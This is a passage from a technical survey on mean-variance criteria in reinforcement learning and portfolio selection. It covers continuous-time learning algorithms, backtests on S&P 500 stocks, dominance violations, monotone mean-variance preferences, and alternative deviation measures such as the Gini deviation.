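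Trading less often has a similar effect. In the example, wealth passes the target if the asset gains more than σ²/(μ − r), or about 14%, between two trades. With daily trading, that would take a gain of over 11 standard deviations, but with monthly trading it would happen in roughly one month in fifty.

Chau, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Continuous-Time Optimal Investment with Portfolio Constraints*, study investors who maximize expected utility, including a quadratic utility closely related to the mean-variance objective. They find that exploration spreads out final wealth and gives it a heavier tail. If the investor must keep the fraction of wealth in the asset within set limits, the best policy draws that fraction from a normal distribution cut off at those limits. The loss from exploration becomes negligible when the investor can neither borrow nor sell short.

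### Learning without estimating the market

Huang, Jia and Zhou (2024), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, keep the wealth target and the Gaussian policy but replace the learning method. They point out that EMV's second step, which minimizes squared temporal-difference errors, favors a cost function that fluctuates little over one that is correct. Even a correct cost function leaves errors because prices are random, and over short intervals this randomness dominates. This flaw may be one reason EMV fell short of the best plan.

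Their algorithm instead requires the errors to average zero when weighted by anything the investor knew beforehand. It updates the policy using a gradient estimated from wealth and positions, and updates w much as EMV does. With several stocks, it learns how strongly each position should respond to the gap w − x. It never estimates the drifts and covariances separately.

Huang and colleagues also explain why a small investor learns nothing about the market by exploring. The investor's trades do not move prices, so the investor can calculate afterward what any other position would have earned. Their algorithm needs random positions only because its gradient formula doesn't work without them. They therefore train on simulated trades with random positions and use the average position for real trades. They prove that reducing the randomness leaves the mean of final wealth unchanged and cannot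 raise its variance.

Their main theorem is a bound on regret, the total shortfall from the best possible result during learning. Let SR* be the Sharpe ratio of the best plan and SRₙ the ratio of the plan at episode n. Then

E[Σ (SR* − SRₙ)] ≤ C + C√(N (log N)^p log log N),

where the sum runs over N episodes, and C and p are constants that do not depend on N. Apart from the logarithms, the average shortfall per episode falls as 1/√N, so a hundred times as many episodes cut the bound to about a tenth. The proof assumes constant drifts and volatilities, and the theorem gives no value for C.

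Real investors have only one history to learn from. For a single asset, they must learn the slope (μ − r)/σ². If μ − r = 6% and σ = 20%, the slope is 1.5, and a direct estimate from ten years of prices has a standard error of about 1.6. A better algorithm can use these prices more carefully but is still limited to the information they contain.

### Tests on S&P 500 stocks

Wang (2019), in *Large scale continuous-time mean-variance portfolio allocation via reinforcement learning*, extended EMV to many stocks and ran an early test on real prices. One experiment trained on monthly data from 1990 to 2000 and tested on the following ten years. Another trained on daily data from 2017 and tested on 2018. Annual returns were above 10% in most experiments.

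The study by Huang and colleagues is larger. It uses 300 stocks from the S&P 500 index and 100 experiments, each with ten of these stocks chosen at random. All methods used 1990–2000 for training or estimation, and the test ran from 2000 to 2020. The portfolios aimed for a 15% annual return where the method needed a target, and the investor rebalanced them monthly. These are average results before trading costs for the new strategy and five of its 13 competitors:

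| Strategy | Annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak | Bankruptcies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned strategy | 12.2% | 23.2% | 0.53 | 62.1% | 0% |
| Equal weights | 10.3% | 21.8% | 0.48 | 58.5% | 0% |
| Minimum variance | 8.9% | 18.3% | 0.50 | 49.7% | 0% |
| Single-period mean-variance | 4.2% | 14.8% | 0.30 | 44.3% | 0% |
| Continuous-time formula with estimated coefficients | −6.8% | 122% | 0.08 | 82.7% | 39% |
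| S&P 500 index | 4.1% | 18.9% | 0.22 | 56.8% | – |

The contrast with the fifth row is the strongest evidence for the method. Both strategies aim at a wealth target, but putting estimated coefficients into the exact formula led to enormous positions and bankruptcy in 39 of the 100 experiments.

The comparison with the index is weaker because the study included only stocks that remained listed from 1990 to 2020. This leaves out companies that failed, which an investor in 2000 could not have identified in advance. An equally weighted portfolio of the same stocks is a fairer benchmark, and it also did far better than the index. The learned strategy ended with more wealth than this portfolio in 70 of the 100 experiments.

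The two strategies also traded similarly, both with a monthly turnover of just under 6%, and the learned strategy's total exposure to stocks averaged 102% of wealth. Its advantage over the older formula may therefore come largely from not acting on noisy estimates. It took 521 days on average to recover from losses, compared with 544 for equal weighting, and each figure has a standard error of about 30 days. These figures do not support Huang and colleagues' description of its recovery as decisively faster than that of any other method.

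The results also differed by decade. From 2000 to 2010, when the index lost 2.6% a year, the learned strategy returned 9.8% a year and had the highest Sharpe ratio, 0.37. From 2010 to 2020 it returned 14.5% a year with a ratio of 0.78, but several methods that used more leverage had higher ratios. Trading costs of 0.5% reduced its return over the full period only slightly, to 11.8%. The 100 experiments all use the same twenty years of market history, so they are weak evidence of how the strategy would perform under different market conditions.

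### Learning an equilibrium strategy

The methods so far learn committed plans. *Learning Equilibrium Mean-Variance Strategy* (Dai, Dong and Jia, 2021) develops an algorithm for investors who want a plan they will still follow later. The algorithm applies the mean-variance objective to the logarithm of final wealth, maximizing E[log x_T] − β Var[log x_T] plus an entropy bonus at every moment.

In a market with constant coefficients, the equilibrium fraction of wealth in the asset is again normally distributed, with

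mean (μ − r)/((1 + 2β)σ²) and variance λ/((1 + 2β)σ²).

In the market with a drift of 30% and a volatility of 20%, β = 3 gives an average fraction of 7/7 = 1, so the investor puts everything into the asset and borrows nothing. Because the formula gives a fraction of wealth, richer investors put more money into the asset, which they did not do under the earlier equilibrium plan with a constant β. If the drift depends on an observable market condition, another term adjusts for the correlation between that condition and the asset's price.

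The variance of the exploration no longer declines over the year. This is because an equilibrium investor does not change later positions to offset earlier gains or losses, so noise does as much harm at the start as at the end.

Learning is harder to analyze here because no policy improvement theorem applies. Each update chooses the best current action assuming the old policy will be followed later, but the update also changes the later policy, so the overall objective can get worse. Dai and colleagues still prove convergence for a market whose drift fluctuates around a long-run average. Their proof requires either a starting policy close to the equilibrium or an extra condition on the market, which holds when the link between the drift and the asset's price is weak enough.

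*Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) learns a policy that chooses a single position in each situation instead of randomizing. In its mean-variance example, the learned policy closely matched the exact equilibrium.

### Exploration that shrinks with uncertainty

An entropy bonus with a fixed λ keeps the investor exploring even after the drift is known. In *A Bayesian oriented exploration and reinforcement learning in continuous-time mean-variance portfolio optimization*, Chen, Yu and Zhao (2026) proposed linking exploration to what the investor still doesn't know.

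The investor starts with a normal prior over the asset's Sharpe ratio and updates it as prices arrive. If volatility is known and the prior variance is v, the posterior variance after t years is v/(1 + vt), regardless of how the investor trades. Starting from v = 1, it falls to 0.5 after one year and 0.1 after nine.

At each moment the investor draws a possible Sharpe ratio and takes the position that would be best if that ratio were the true one. The objective combines the squared distance from w with a penalty for drawing from a distribution that differs from the investor's beliefs. The best distribution is normal, and its variance is c/(c + 2) times the variance of the beliefs, where c sets the strength of the penalty, so c = 2 gives half the variance.

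This also changes the behavior near the target, because each position is the drawn ratio times (w − x)/σ, and so its noise shrinks to zero as wealth x approaches the target w. Wealth that starts below w therefore stays below it, even with exploration.

Chen and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm converges in a market with constant coefficients, and they report better risk-adjusted results than two baselines, including one that combines Bayesian updating with an entropy bonus. They agree with Huang and colleagues that a small investor's random trades give no new information about the drift. These trades only provide varied outcomes for improving the policy. The method assumes that the drift is constant. If it changes, the investor's beliefs will keep narrowing around an outdated value.

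### What the price models leave out

Most of these models assume that prices never jump. Researchers have extended both committed and equilibrium plans to prices with jumps. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that an algorithm designed for diffusions can also work with jumps, but their own regret bound does not cover that case.

An investor can adjust the position throughout a fall in price only if the price does not jump. The investor in the earlier example, who has a wealth of 1 and 3.26 invested in the asset, would lose everything if the price suddenly fell by 31%. A sudden rise of more than 14% would take wealth past the target even without exploration noise.

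The simplest models also leave out changes in volatility, trading costs and the effect of the investor's own trades on prices. In these models, short-term returns are normally distributed, whereas real returns have fat tails. Training on real prices exposes an algorithm to some of these features, but only to the crashes and jumps in the data.

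## Penalizing good outcomes and violating dominance

A mean-variance investor whose wealth jumps past the target will bet against a rising asset to bring that wealth back down. People may find this absurd for either of two reasons. The asymmetry objection is that variance counts returns above the mean as risk, although few people mind unexpectedly high returns. The dominance objection is that the score E[G] − β Var[G] can rank one option below another even when the second is never better and sometimes worse.

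### Asymmetry and dominance

A lottery ticket pays 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while a contract pays 2 with probability 0.9 and loses 8 otherwise. Both have mean 1 and variance 9, so they have the same score for every β. Many people would prefer the ticket because it cannot lose money. But the contract usually pays 2 more than the ticket, so indifference between them is not a logical mistake, and the asymmetry objection is about whose preferences the score describes.

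The dominance objection is more serious. Suppose someone offers the agent a gift that is equally likely to be worth 30 or nothing. The gift has mean 15 and variance 225, so with β = 0.1 it scores 15 − 22.5 = −7.5. Refusing it gives nothing for certain and scores 0. An agent that maximizes the score therefore refuses, even though accepting could not leave it worse off.

This violates dominance monotonicity, which requires an option to rank at least as high as another if it is never worse and sometimes better. Dynamic programming relies on a different kind of monotonicity, which concerns how a better continuation at a later state affects the value at the start.

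The problem begins well before the gift becomes worse than nothing:

| Even chance of winning | Mean | Variance | Score with β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 30 | 15 | 225 | −7.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | −200 |

Every increase in the prize beyond 10 lowers the score.

The Sharpe ratio has the same defect. Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025), in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences*, compare a position that pays −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 with equal probability to one that pays −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4. The second position never pays less than the first, but its ratio is lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.81. If the investor gives away 0.9 of the 2.4, leaving a top payoff of 1.5, the ratio rises to 0.82.

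Penalizing only returns below the mean would not necessarily fix the dominance problem. If the penalty is large enough, a windfall can still lower the score, because it raises the mean and ordinary outcomes then fall below it.

### Where the criterion respects dominance

In the target reformulation, the score of an option with mean y is the average of the quadratic utility G − β(G − y)², which peaks at G = y + 1/(2β) and falls beyond it. For the gift, the peak is at 15 + 5 = 20. Winning 30 has a utility of 7.5, while winning 20 would have a utility of 17.5, so the last 10 units of the prize lower the utility.

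We can turn this into an exact condition. Take any return G and remove some amount Y ≥ 0, which may depend on the outcome. Expanding the variance gives

score(G − Y) = score(G) − E[Y(1 − 2β(G − E[G]))] − β Var[Y].

If G never exceeds E[G] + 1/(2β), the factor multiplying Y is never negative, so removing reward cannot raise the score. Any option that G dominates amounts to G with some reward removed, so it cannot score higher than G.

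Now suppose G sometimes exceeds that level. Removing a small amount from those outcomes makes the middle term a gain proportional to the amount. The last term is proportional to the amount squared, so for a small enough amount the gain is larger. The score therefore respects dominance for G exactly when every outcome satisfies

G ≤ E[G] + 1/(2β).

In the warehouse, the aisle has a mean return of 6 and a best return of 10, so the condition holds when β is at most 0.125. With β = 0.25 and the corridor closed, the robot could stand still for four minutes whenever it found the aisle clear. Its returns would then be 6 and 2 instead of 10 and 2, but its score would rise from 2 to 3.

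The ticket satisfies the condition when β = 0.05, because its prize of 10 is below 1 + 10 = 11. It still scores the same as the contract, so the asymmetry objection applies even where dominance holds.

### Agreement with expected utility

An old defense of the criterion is that it gives the same answers as expected utility, which respects dominance whenever the utility function is increasing. For normally distributed returns and the exponential utility −e^(−cG), the agreement is exact. The expected utility is

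−exp(−c(E[G] − (c/2) Var[G])),

so ranking options by this utility is the same as ranking them by the mean-variance score with β = c/2. For other increasing, concave utilities, the expected utility of a normal return still depends only on its mean and variance. It rises with the mean and falls with the variance, although the trade-off between them need not be linear.

The same holds for elliptical distributions with finite variance, some of which have fat tails. With these distributions, all portfolios of a set of assets have the same shape and differ only in center and width. If losses are unbounded, a wider distribution has a greater chance of a very bad outcome than a narrower one, so it cannot dominate the narrower one. Between portfolios of equal width, one can dominate another only by having a higher mean, which also gives it a higher score.

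This defense works for a single choice among such portfolios, but an agent that acts repeatedly can change the shape of its returns. The committed investor of the previous section starts with an asset whose short-term returns are normal and ends with wealth that stays below a ceiling but has a long tail of losses. A normal return has no upper limit, so it always breaks the condition above. Choices among normal returns avoid violating dominance only because no option is a trimmed version of another, and an agent that can wait, waste or decline reward does have trimmed versions to choose from.

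The mean-variance criterion approximates expected utility for small risks, whatever their distribution. Consider an investor with logarithmic utility and wealth of 5, for whom β = 0.1 is the right coefficient for small risks. An even chance of winning 1 is worth √(5 × 6) − 5 ≈ 0.477 to this investor, and its mean-variance score is 0.475. But the score for an even chance of winning 30 is −7.5, although the gamble is worth √(5 × 35) − 5 ≈ 8.2 to the investor.

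Levy and Markowitz (1979), in *Approximating Expected Utility by a Function of Mean and Variance*, tested the approximation on the annual returns of mutual funds. It ranked the funds almost exactly as expected utility did for several common utility functions. These results support using the criterion for diversified portfolios. But a diversified fund rarely multiplies an investor's wealth in a year, so the results provide little evidence about tasks in which one success brings most of the reward.

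### When steadiness is the goal

Another defense is that the user may want similar results, like the manufacturer in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's example. For such a user, extra material on one component is a defect.

This answers both objections well, but it shows that the "reward" in such a task does not measure how good an outcome is. A designer who knows the right amount should usually specify it directly. Suppose each component needs a coating of 50 micrometers. A machine that always deposits 60 and one that always deposits 50 both have zero variance, but the first has a higher mean, so it has a higher mean-variance score for every β. Penalizing the squared distance from 50 would favor the correct machine. This penalty is also an ordinary expectation, so it avoids the squared mean that makes variance hard to optimize.

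Variance is the better choice when outcomes should be similar to each other but don't have to be at any particular level, as when a set of parts must match.

### Keeping β small

A cautious user can rule out violations in advance if returns are bounded. If every return lies between a and b, no outcome can exceed the mean by more than b − a, so

β ≤ 1/(2(b − a))

is small enough for every policy. For returns between 0 and 30, this means that β can be at most 1/60.

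This bound on β keeps the penalty weak. The variance of a return between a and b is at most (b − a)²/4, so the penalty never exceeds an eighth of the range. The robot's returns lie between 2 and 10, which gives β ≤ 0.0625. The aisle and the corridor tie at β = 0.0625, so a robot with β within the bound would never strictly prefer the safe route.

A user can allow a larger β by checking only the policy in use, for which the condition is β ≤ 1/(2(b − E[G])). The limit for the aisle is 0.125, so β can still be large enough for the robot to choose the corridor. But the limit depends on the policy's mean return, so the user has to check it again as the agent learns.

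A small coefficient gives no such protection if the penalty is on the standard deviation. With a penalty of k standard deviations, a gift that arrives with probability p scores below nothing whenever

k > √(p/(1 − p)),

regardless of its size. For a gift with a 1% chance of arriving, any k above about 0.1 is enough.

### Monotone mean-variance preferences

One can also avoid violating dominance by changing the criterion instead of restricting β. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, proposed a score that matches the mean-variance score wherever the latter respects dominance. They showed that, among scores that always respect dominance, theirs is the best approximation to the original.

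Černý and colleagues write it in a form that is easy to interpret. Before computing the score, set aside whatever part of the return would lower it:

maximum over Y ≥ 0 of E[G − Y] − β Var[G − Y].

The score excludes Y, but the agent still keeps it. For the gift of 30, the best choice is to exclude 20 and count the prize as 10, which gives a score of 2.5, so the agent accepts the gift. If G satisfies the condition above, the best choice is Y = 0, which gives the ordinary score.

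An equivalent form uses the target y. The quadratic utility still rises to its peak at y + 1/(2β), but then stays flat instead of falling. For a fixed y, the objective is again an expected utility, so a planner can use the same enlarged state of position and accumulated reward.

In the two-stage example with β = 3, always taking the second reward now scores 1.083, while declining it after a win scores 1, so the agent no longer declines it.

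However, a flat utility means that extra reward can be worth nothing. With β = 0.1, an even chance of a million scores 2.5, the same as an even chance of 10, so the agent has no reason to either waste the surplus or collect it. *Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences* (2025) describes a further 2024 modification by Wang and colleagues that makes the preferences strictly monotone. In many cases, the original, monotone and strictly monotone versions lead to the same optimal investment strategies.

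The asymmetry objection also remains partly valid. Returns between the mean and the peak still add to the penalty, and the ticket and the contract still tie when β = 0.05.

### Continuous prices and jumps

In the investment models of the previous section, the repair often leaves the optimal portfolio unchanged. Strub and Li proved in 2020 that the two criteria lead to the same portfolio when asset prices are continuous, as Hu, Shi and Xu (2023) recount in *Constrained Monotone Mean-Variance Problem*. This happens because optimal final wealth stays in the region where the ordinary score is consistent with dominance. In the simplest model, that region ends at the target w, and wealth stays below it.

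The agreement can fail when prices jump, because a jump can carry wealth past the target. Černý and colleagues show that a monotone investor then stops holding risky assets and keeps the surplus, instead of betting against those assets. Below the target, the investor still invests an amount proportional to the shortfall, as long as returns in different periods are independent.

They also find that the highest Sharpe ratio achievable after setting aside the surplus follows the same compounding rule as before, except that when there are jumps, k must be calculated from returns with their largest gains cut off.

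These results make the dominance objection weak for frequent trading in assets whose prices rarely jump. They do not apply to a general MDP, where rewards arrive in lumps and the agent cannot reduce its exposure smoothly as it approaches a target.

### Monotone penalties on single rewards

Penalizing per-step variance can also violate dominance, because the penalty can apply to rewards that involve no uncertainty. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: a Martingale Approach to Reward Uncertainty* (Vadori et al., 2020) gives an example with two states. Without noise, the agent can choose a reward of 2 or 4 in one state and 10 or 8 in the other. If it spends half its time in each state, always taking the larger reward gives a mean of 7 and a per-step variance of 9, while taking 4 and 8 gives a mean of 6 and a variance of 4. When β is above 0.2, the agent therefore takes 8 when it could have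 10. The paper proposes penalizing only the unpredictable part of the rewards, which makes the penalty zero in this example.

Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, start from a similar idea. They give each time step its own target, the average reward at that step among episodes still running, and penalize squared deviations from it. A predictable sequence of rewards of fixed length then has no penalty, even if the rewards differ between steps. In a simulation of selling a million shares over five days, a sufficiently risk-averse trader with these separate targets sold everything at once. Under ordinary per-step variance, the trader never did so, however large β was, because it would concentrate the cost in one step.

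They also built a monotone version for reinforcement learning. If a reward exceeds its target by x, the penalty is βx² up to x = 1/(2β) and x − 1/(4β) after that. Past that point, each extra unit of reward adds one unit to the penalty, so the reward minus the penalty stays constant.

They solved a small grid world exactly to see how the optimal policies behave. The agent loses 1 unit of reward per step, gains 35 at the goal and loses 35 if it hits an obstacle. It moves randomly on 8% of steps. The shortest path reaches the goal on the fourth step if no random move interferes.

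With separate targets but no monotone correction, agents with intermediate risk aversion took this path almost to the end, then made two needless moves and entered the goal on the sixth step. Random moves delay many episodes, so a high target for the fourth step would often lead to a large shortfall, while a low target would make an early arrival count as a large deviation. By the sixth step the agent has usually had time to reach the goal, so a high target is less likely to lead to a large shortfall.

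The monotone version did not cure this. Its agents still made two unnecessary moves at some levels of risk aversion, and a round trip just before the goal at others. The correction protects each step's reward separately, but waiting moves reward from one step to another:

| Path without random moves | Reward on step 4 | Reward on step 5 | Reward on step 6 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
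| Enter the goal at once | 35 | – | – | 32 |
| Wait for two steps | −1 | −1 | 35 | 30 |

The direct path has a higher total reward but not a higher reward on every step, since the waiting agent earns 35 on step 6. A score that respects dominance at each step can therefore still favor the path with the lower total. Cacciamani and colleagues suggest letting the agent hold back part of a reward and count it later, but they could not solve the resulting problem exactly.

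### Do trained agents discard reward?

An optimal policy that wastes reward is a problem in practice only if training finds it. Cacciamani and colleagues also tried a policy-gradient algorithm with neural networks in the grid world, and it did not reproduce the needless moves, since waiting improves the score only slightly and the algorithm had difficulty finding that gain. They suggest that gradient-based training may often avoid such flaws. That is plausible when the gains are small, but it relies on the algorithm failing to fully optimize its objective.

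Larger distortions do persist after training. Luo and colleagues found in maze experiments that a per-step variance penalty kept trained agents from reaching a goal whose reward was certain, but they do not report how often this happened.

Agents penalized for return variance have shown less sign of wasting reward in tests. In Panda and colleagues' puddle world, the mean return fell only mildly even when β rose to 0.3. They attribute that loss to the agent staying too far from the noisy region, which is overly cautious but doesn't amount to rejecting reward that has no downside.

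Yet this test was far outside the region where the true score respects dominance. With β = 0.1, that region ends 5 units above the mean, while the standard deviation of the return was about 22. An agent that exactly maximized E[G] − β Var[G] could probably have raised its score by lowering the return of its best episodes, if it had a way to do so. The tested agent may have avoided this only because it penalized a substitute for the variance.

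Experiments rarely show whether an agent's mean return fell because it took a safer route or because it threw away an unusually high reward. A plot of mean and variance looks the same in both cases. Poor training can also lower the mean. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared nine measures of spread in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* and found that the variance-based ones led to unstable policy updates.

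A user can check whether the agent has an incentive to waste reward by seeing whether its best returns exceed the mean plus 1/(2β). If returns are spread symmetrically around the mean, some must lie at least one standard deviation above it, so any β above 1/(2 × standard deviation) is too large. The Walker2d robot trained with PPO had returns with a standard deviation of about 1,100, which puts the limit on β at roughly 0.00045.

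## Other measures of spread

The repairs in the previous section either limit β or change how the score treats very high returns. A designer can instead keep the form "mean minus β times spread" and replace the variance with another measure of spread. With some measures, the score respects dominance for every β up to a limit that does not depend on the size of the rewards.

### Definitions and axioms

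The table shows six measures for a return that is equally likely to be 30 or 0, which has a mean of 15. The last column gives the largest β at which the score respects dominance for every possible return.

| Measure | Definition | Value | Largest β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | 225 | None |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the variance | 15 | None |
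| Semivariance | The same average as the variance, but counting returns above the mean as zero | 112.5 | None |
| Lower semideviation | Square root of the semivariance | 10.6 | 1 |
| Mean absolute deviation (MAD) | Average distance from the mean | 15 | 1/2 |
| Gini deviation | Half the average gap between two independent runs | 7.5 | 1 |

The Gini deviation is half the average gap between the returns of two independent runs. Two runs differ by 30 half the time and are otherwise equal, so the average gap is 15 and the Gini deviation is 7.5.

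Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin (2006), in *Generalized deviations in risk analysis*, set out axioms for what they call a deviation measure D:

1. Adding a constant to the return leaves D unchanged.
2. Multiplying the return by a positive number multiplies D by the same number.
3. The deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the deviations: D(X + Y) ≤ D(X) + D(Y).
4. D is zero for a certain return and positive for any other.

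Variance and semivariance fail the second axiom because they grow with the square of the return. The other four measures satisfy all the axioms. With any of these four, the meaning of β does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

### Semivariance

Semivariance, a natural response to the asymmetry objection, can still violate dominance because a larger prize raises the mean and so increases the shortfall when the prize isn't won. With β = 0.1, an even chance of 60 or nothing has a mean of 30 and a semivariance of 450, so it scores 30 − 45 = −15, while getting nothing for certain scores 0. For an even chance of a prize, the score peaks at a prize of 20 and is negative for prizes above 40. Both values are twice those for variance, so the violations begin at larger prizes.

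In general, adding reward to an already good outcome lowers the score whenever β times the MAD is greater than 1. No positive β prevents this in every task, because the MAD grows with the scale of the rewards.

Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, show how penalizing semivariance affects an agent that acts repeatedly. Suppose the agent collects 11 each time a fair coin lands heads, until the first tails. If it has won anything, it can then take one more unit. With β = 0.1, the best policy declines that unit whenever the agent has collected 22 or more. Half of all episodes end with nothing, and their shortfall below the mean grows as the mean rises. Each unit added to the mean therefore adds at least 11 to the semivariance, which raises the penalty by at least 1.1, more than the unit gained. Baier and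 colleagues give such an example for every positive β.

They also show that the best policy under a semivariance penalty may have to randomize. With β = 0.01, an agent that can choose between a guaranteed 40 and a gamble with a 50% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing does best by gambling about 21% of the time. Under a variance penalty, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

In 2022, Ma and colleagues developed reinforcement learning algorithms with a semivariance penalty. Their algorithms use the average-reward setting, as Luo and colleagues note in their 2025 comparison, so the penalty applies to the long-run spread of rewards rather than the spread of an episode's total reward. The dominance problem still arises, since the even chance of 60 or nothing can be the reward at each step.

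Measuring shortfalls from a fixed target τ solves the problem. The agent then maximizes the average of

G − β max(0, τ − G)²,

which rises with G everywhere. With τ = 15 and β = 0.1, the even chance of 30 scores 3.75 and the even chance of 60 scores 18.75. The objective is also an ordinary expectation, so the agent needs no double sampling. Baier and colleagues show that a planner can optimize penalties of this kind in pseudopolynomial time with a deterministic policy. But the user has to choose τ, and the penalty no longer measures spread alone. A certain return of 0 has no spread, yet with τ = 15 it scores −22.5.

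### Why some limits on β work

Suppose we improve an option by adding an amount Y that is never negative. The mean rises by E[Y]. By the third axiom, the deviation rises by at most D(Y). If D(Y) is never more than E[Y], the score changes by at least

E[Y] − βE[Y] = (1 − β)E[Y],

which is not negative when β ≤ 1.

The lower semideviation meets this condition because Y can't fall below its mean by more than E[Y]. Rockafellar and colleagues use the term "lower range dominance" for the general property that a deviation is at most the distance from the mean down to the lowest possible outcome. The MAD can be up to twice that distance, so its limit is 1/2. The standard deviation has no such bound, as the rare gift example in the previous section shows.

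A rare gift also shows that the limits can't be any higher. If a gift of size x arrives with probability p, the scores are:

- lower semideviation: px(1 − β√(1 − p))
- MAD: px(1 − 2β(1 − p))
- Gini deviation: px(1 − β(1 − p))

For any β above the limit, a small enough p makes the score negative, so the agent refuses the gift.

The "semi-MAD" counts only shortfalls below the mean. It is exactly half the MAD for every distribution, because the total shortfall always equals the total surplus above the mean. Using it doubles the limit on β to 1, but the objective is the same.

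### The limit for Gini deviation

Let q(u) be the return that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed, so that q(0.5) is the median. Then

E[G] = ∫ q(u) du and GD[G] = ∫ (2u − 1) q(u) du,

where GD is the Gini deviation and both integrals run from 0 to 1. The second formula gives the best episodes weights near +1 and the worst ones weights near −1. For the even chance of 30, q(u) is 0 up to u = 0.5 and 30 after that, and the integral is again 7.5.

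Subtracting β times the second formula from the first gives

E[G] − β GD[G] = ∫ (1 + β − 2βu) q(u) du.

The weight on q(u) falls from 1 + β for the worst episodes to 1 − β for the best. An option that dominates another has a q(u) at least as high for every u. When β ≤ 1, no weight is negative, so the dominant option can't score lower. When β > 1, the weights are negative for u above (1 + β)/(2β), so raising only the returns in that range lowers the score.

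With β = 1, the score E[G] − GD[G] is the average return of the worse of two independent runs, because the smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them.

For the warehouse robot, a variance penalty that was guaranteed to respect dominance was too weak to make the robot strictly prefer the corridor. The limits for these measures allow a strong enough penalty. The aisle has a Gini deviation of 2, a MAD of 4 and a lower semideviation of 2.83. The robot prefers the corridor when β is above 0.5, 0.25 and 0.35 respectively, and each of these thresholds is below the limit for its measure.

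A measure that respects dominance can still be open to the asymmetry objection. The lottery ticket and the contract from the previous section have the same Gini deviation (0.9) and the same MAD (1.8), so these measures treat the ticket's rare win like the contract's rare loss. The lower semideviation distinguishes them, at 0.95 for the ticket and 2.85 for the contract. It is the only one of the six measures in the table that does this and can also guarantee that dominance is respected.

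### Glasser's inequality

The 2023 paper in which Luo and colleagues propose the Gini deviation for reinforcement learning gives Glasser's inequality as Var[G] ≥ √3 GD[G]. The 2025 comparison repeats it. The inequality actually holds for the standard deviation:

√Var[G] ≥ √3 GD[G].

A return spread uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12 ≈ 0.083 and a Gini deviation of 1/6. Multiplying the Gini deviation by √3 gives about 0.289, which is larger than the variance, so the printed inequality fails. The product equals the standard deviation, so the correct version holds with equality.

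The correct inequality follows from the quantile formula. Subtracting the mean from q(u) does not change the integral, because the weights 2u − 1 average to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the integral by the standard deviation times 1/√3, because ∫ (2u − 1)² du = 1/3.

A low standard deviation therefore guarantees a low Gini deviation, but the reverse is not true. A reward of 1,000 that occurs once in 10,000 episodes has a Gini deviation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10.

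### Planning with absolute deviations

Baier and colleagues prove that the limits of 1/2 for the MAD and 1 for the semi-MAD also hold for MDPs with nonnegative rewards. Within these limits, once the accumulated reward reaches the highest achievable mean, the agent can maximize its expected further reward. Under a variance penalty, it eventually has to minimize that reward.

This also makes the enlarged MDP smaller. In the earlier coin example, where the agent collected 1 for each heads and could then take one more unit, the variance proof gave a saturation point above 1,000. For the MAD, the planner must track totals only up to the highest achievable mean, which is 2.

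The planner can then write the problem in terms of frequencies, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis did for variance. Let x(w) be the probability of finishing with total w and let e be the mean. The planner maximizes

e − β Σ x(w)|w − e|.

This program is quadratic because both x(w) and e are unknown, and it can be exponentially large in the size of the original MDP. It becomes linear when e is fixed, so a planner could solve it for a grid of values of e, much as it could for the target y.

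As with semivariance, the best policy may have to randomize. In one example, the agent chooses between two options that each give a reward of 1 with probability 3/4. Otherwise the first gives 0 and the second gives 2. With β = 4, which is far above the limit, the second option scores −0.25 and the first scores lower, but a coin flip between them scores 0. The Gini deviation never requires randomization. A mixture of two policies has a Gini deviation at least as large as the weighted average of theirs, so it can't score higher than the better of the two.

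For a fixed policy, variance is easier to compute than the mean absolute deviation (MAD). Sobel's recursion gives the variance from a set of linear equations. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether the MAD is above a given number is PP-hard, even when there are no choices and no loops. The class PP includes NP, and a typical PP problem is to decide whether at least half of a huge number of possibilities have some property.

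The proof uses the fact that the MAD contains this kind of information. If returns are whole numbers, moving the reference point from t to t + ½ changes the average distance to it by

½(P(G ≤ t) − P(G > t)).

A fast method for computing the MAD could also be used to find the probability that the return exceeds t, which is known to be hard to compute. If rewards are small whole numbers, a planner can still track every possible total reward.

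### The Gini policy gradient

A learning agent can estimate the gradient of the Gini deviation from sampled episodes. Luo and colleagues start from the quantile formula, so they need to know how each quantile moves when the policy changes. If F(t) is the probability that the return is at most t, then F(q(u)) = u. Differentiating this equation shows that a policy change that makes returns below q(u) more likely lowers q(u). Substituting this into the formula gives

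∇GD[G] = −E[z ∫ (2F(t) − 1) dt],

where z is again the gradient of the log-probability of the episode, and the integral runs from that episode's return G up to the highest possible return.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run n episodes under the current policy and sort their returns from lowest to highest.
2. Estimate F with a step function that rises by 1/n at each return.
3. For each episode, compute η, the area under 2F − 1 between its return and the highest return in the batch.
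4. Average −ηz over the episodes to estimate the gradient of the Gini deviation.
5. Subtract β times this estimate from the usual gradient of the mean, and update the policy.

The robot's four trips from the earlier example had returns of 2, 5, 5 and 10. F is 1/4 between 2 and 5 and 3/4 between 5 and 10, so η is 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 0. With z = 0.5 for aisle trips and −0.5 for corridor trips, the average of −ηz is 0.5, which is the exact gradient. The gradient of the mean was 0.25, so the robot moves toward the aisle when β is below 0.5 and toward the corridor when it is above. (The 2023 formula divides by n − 1 instead of n, which gives 0.67 here but matters little in large batches.)

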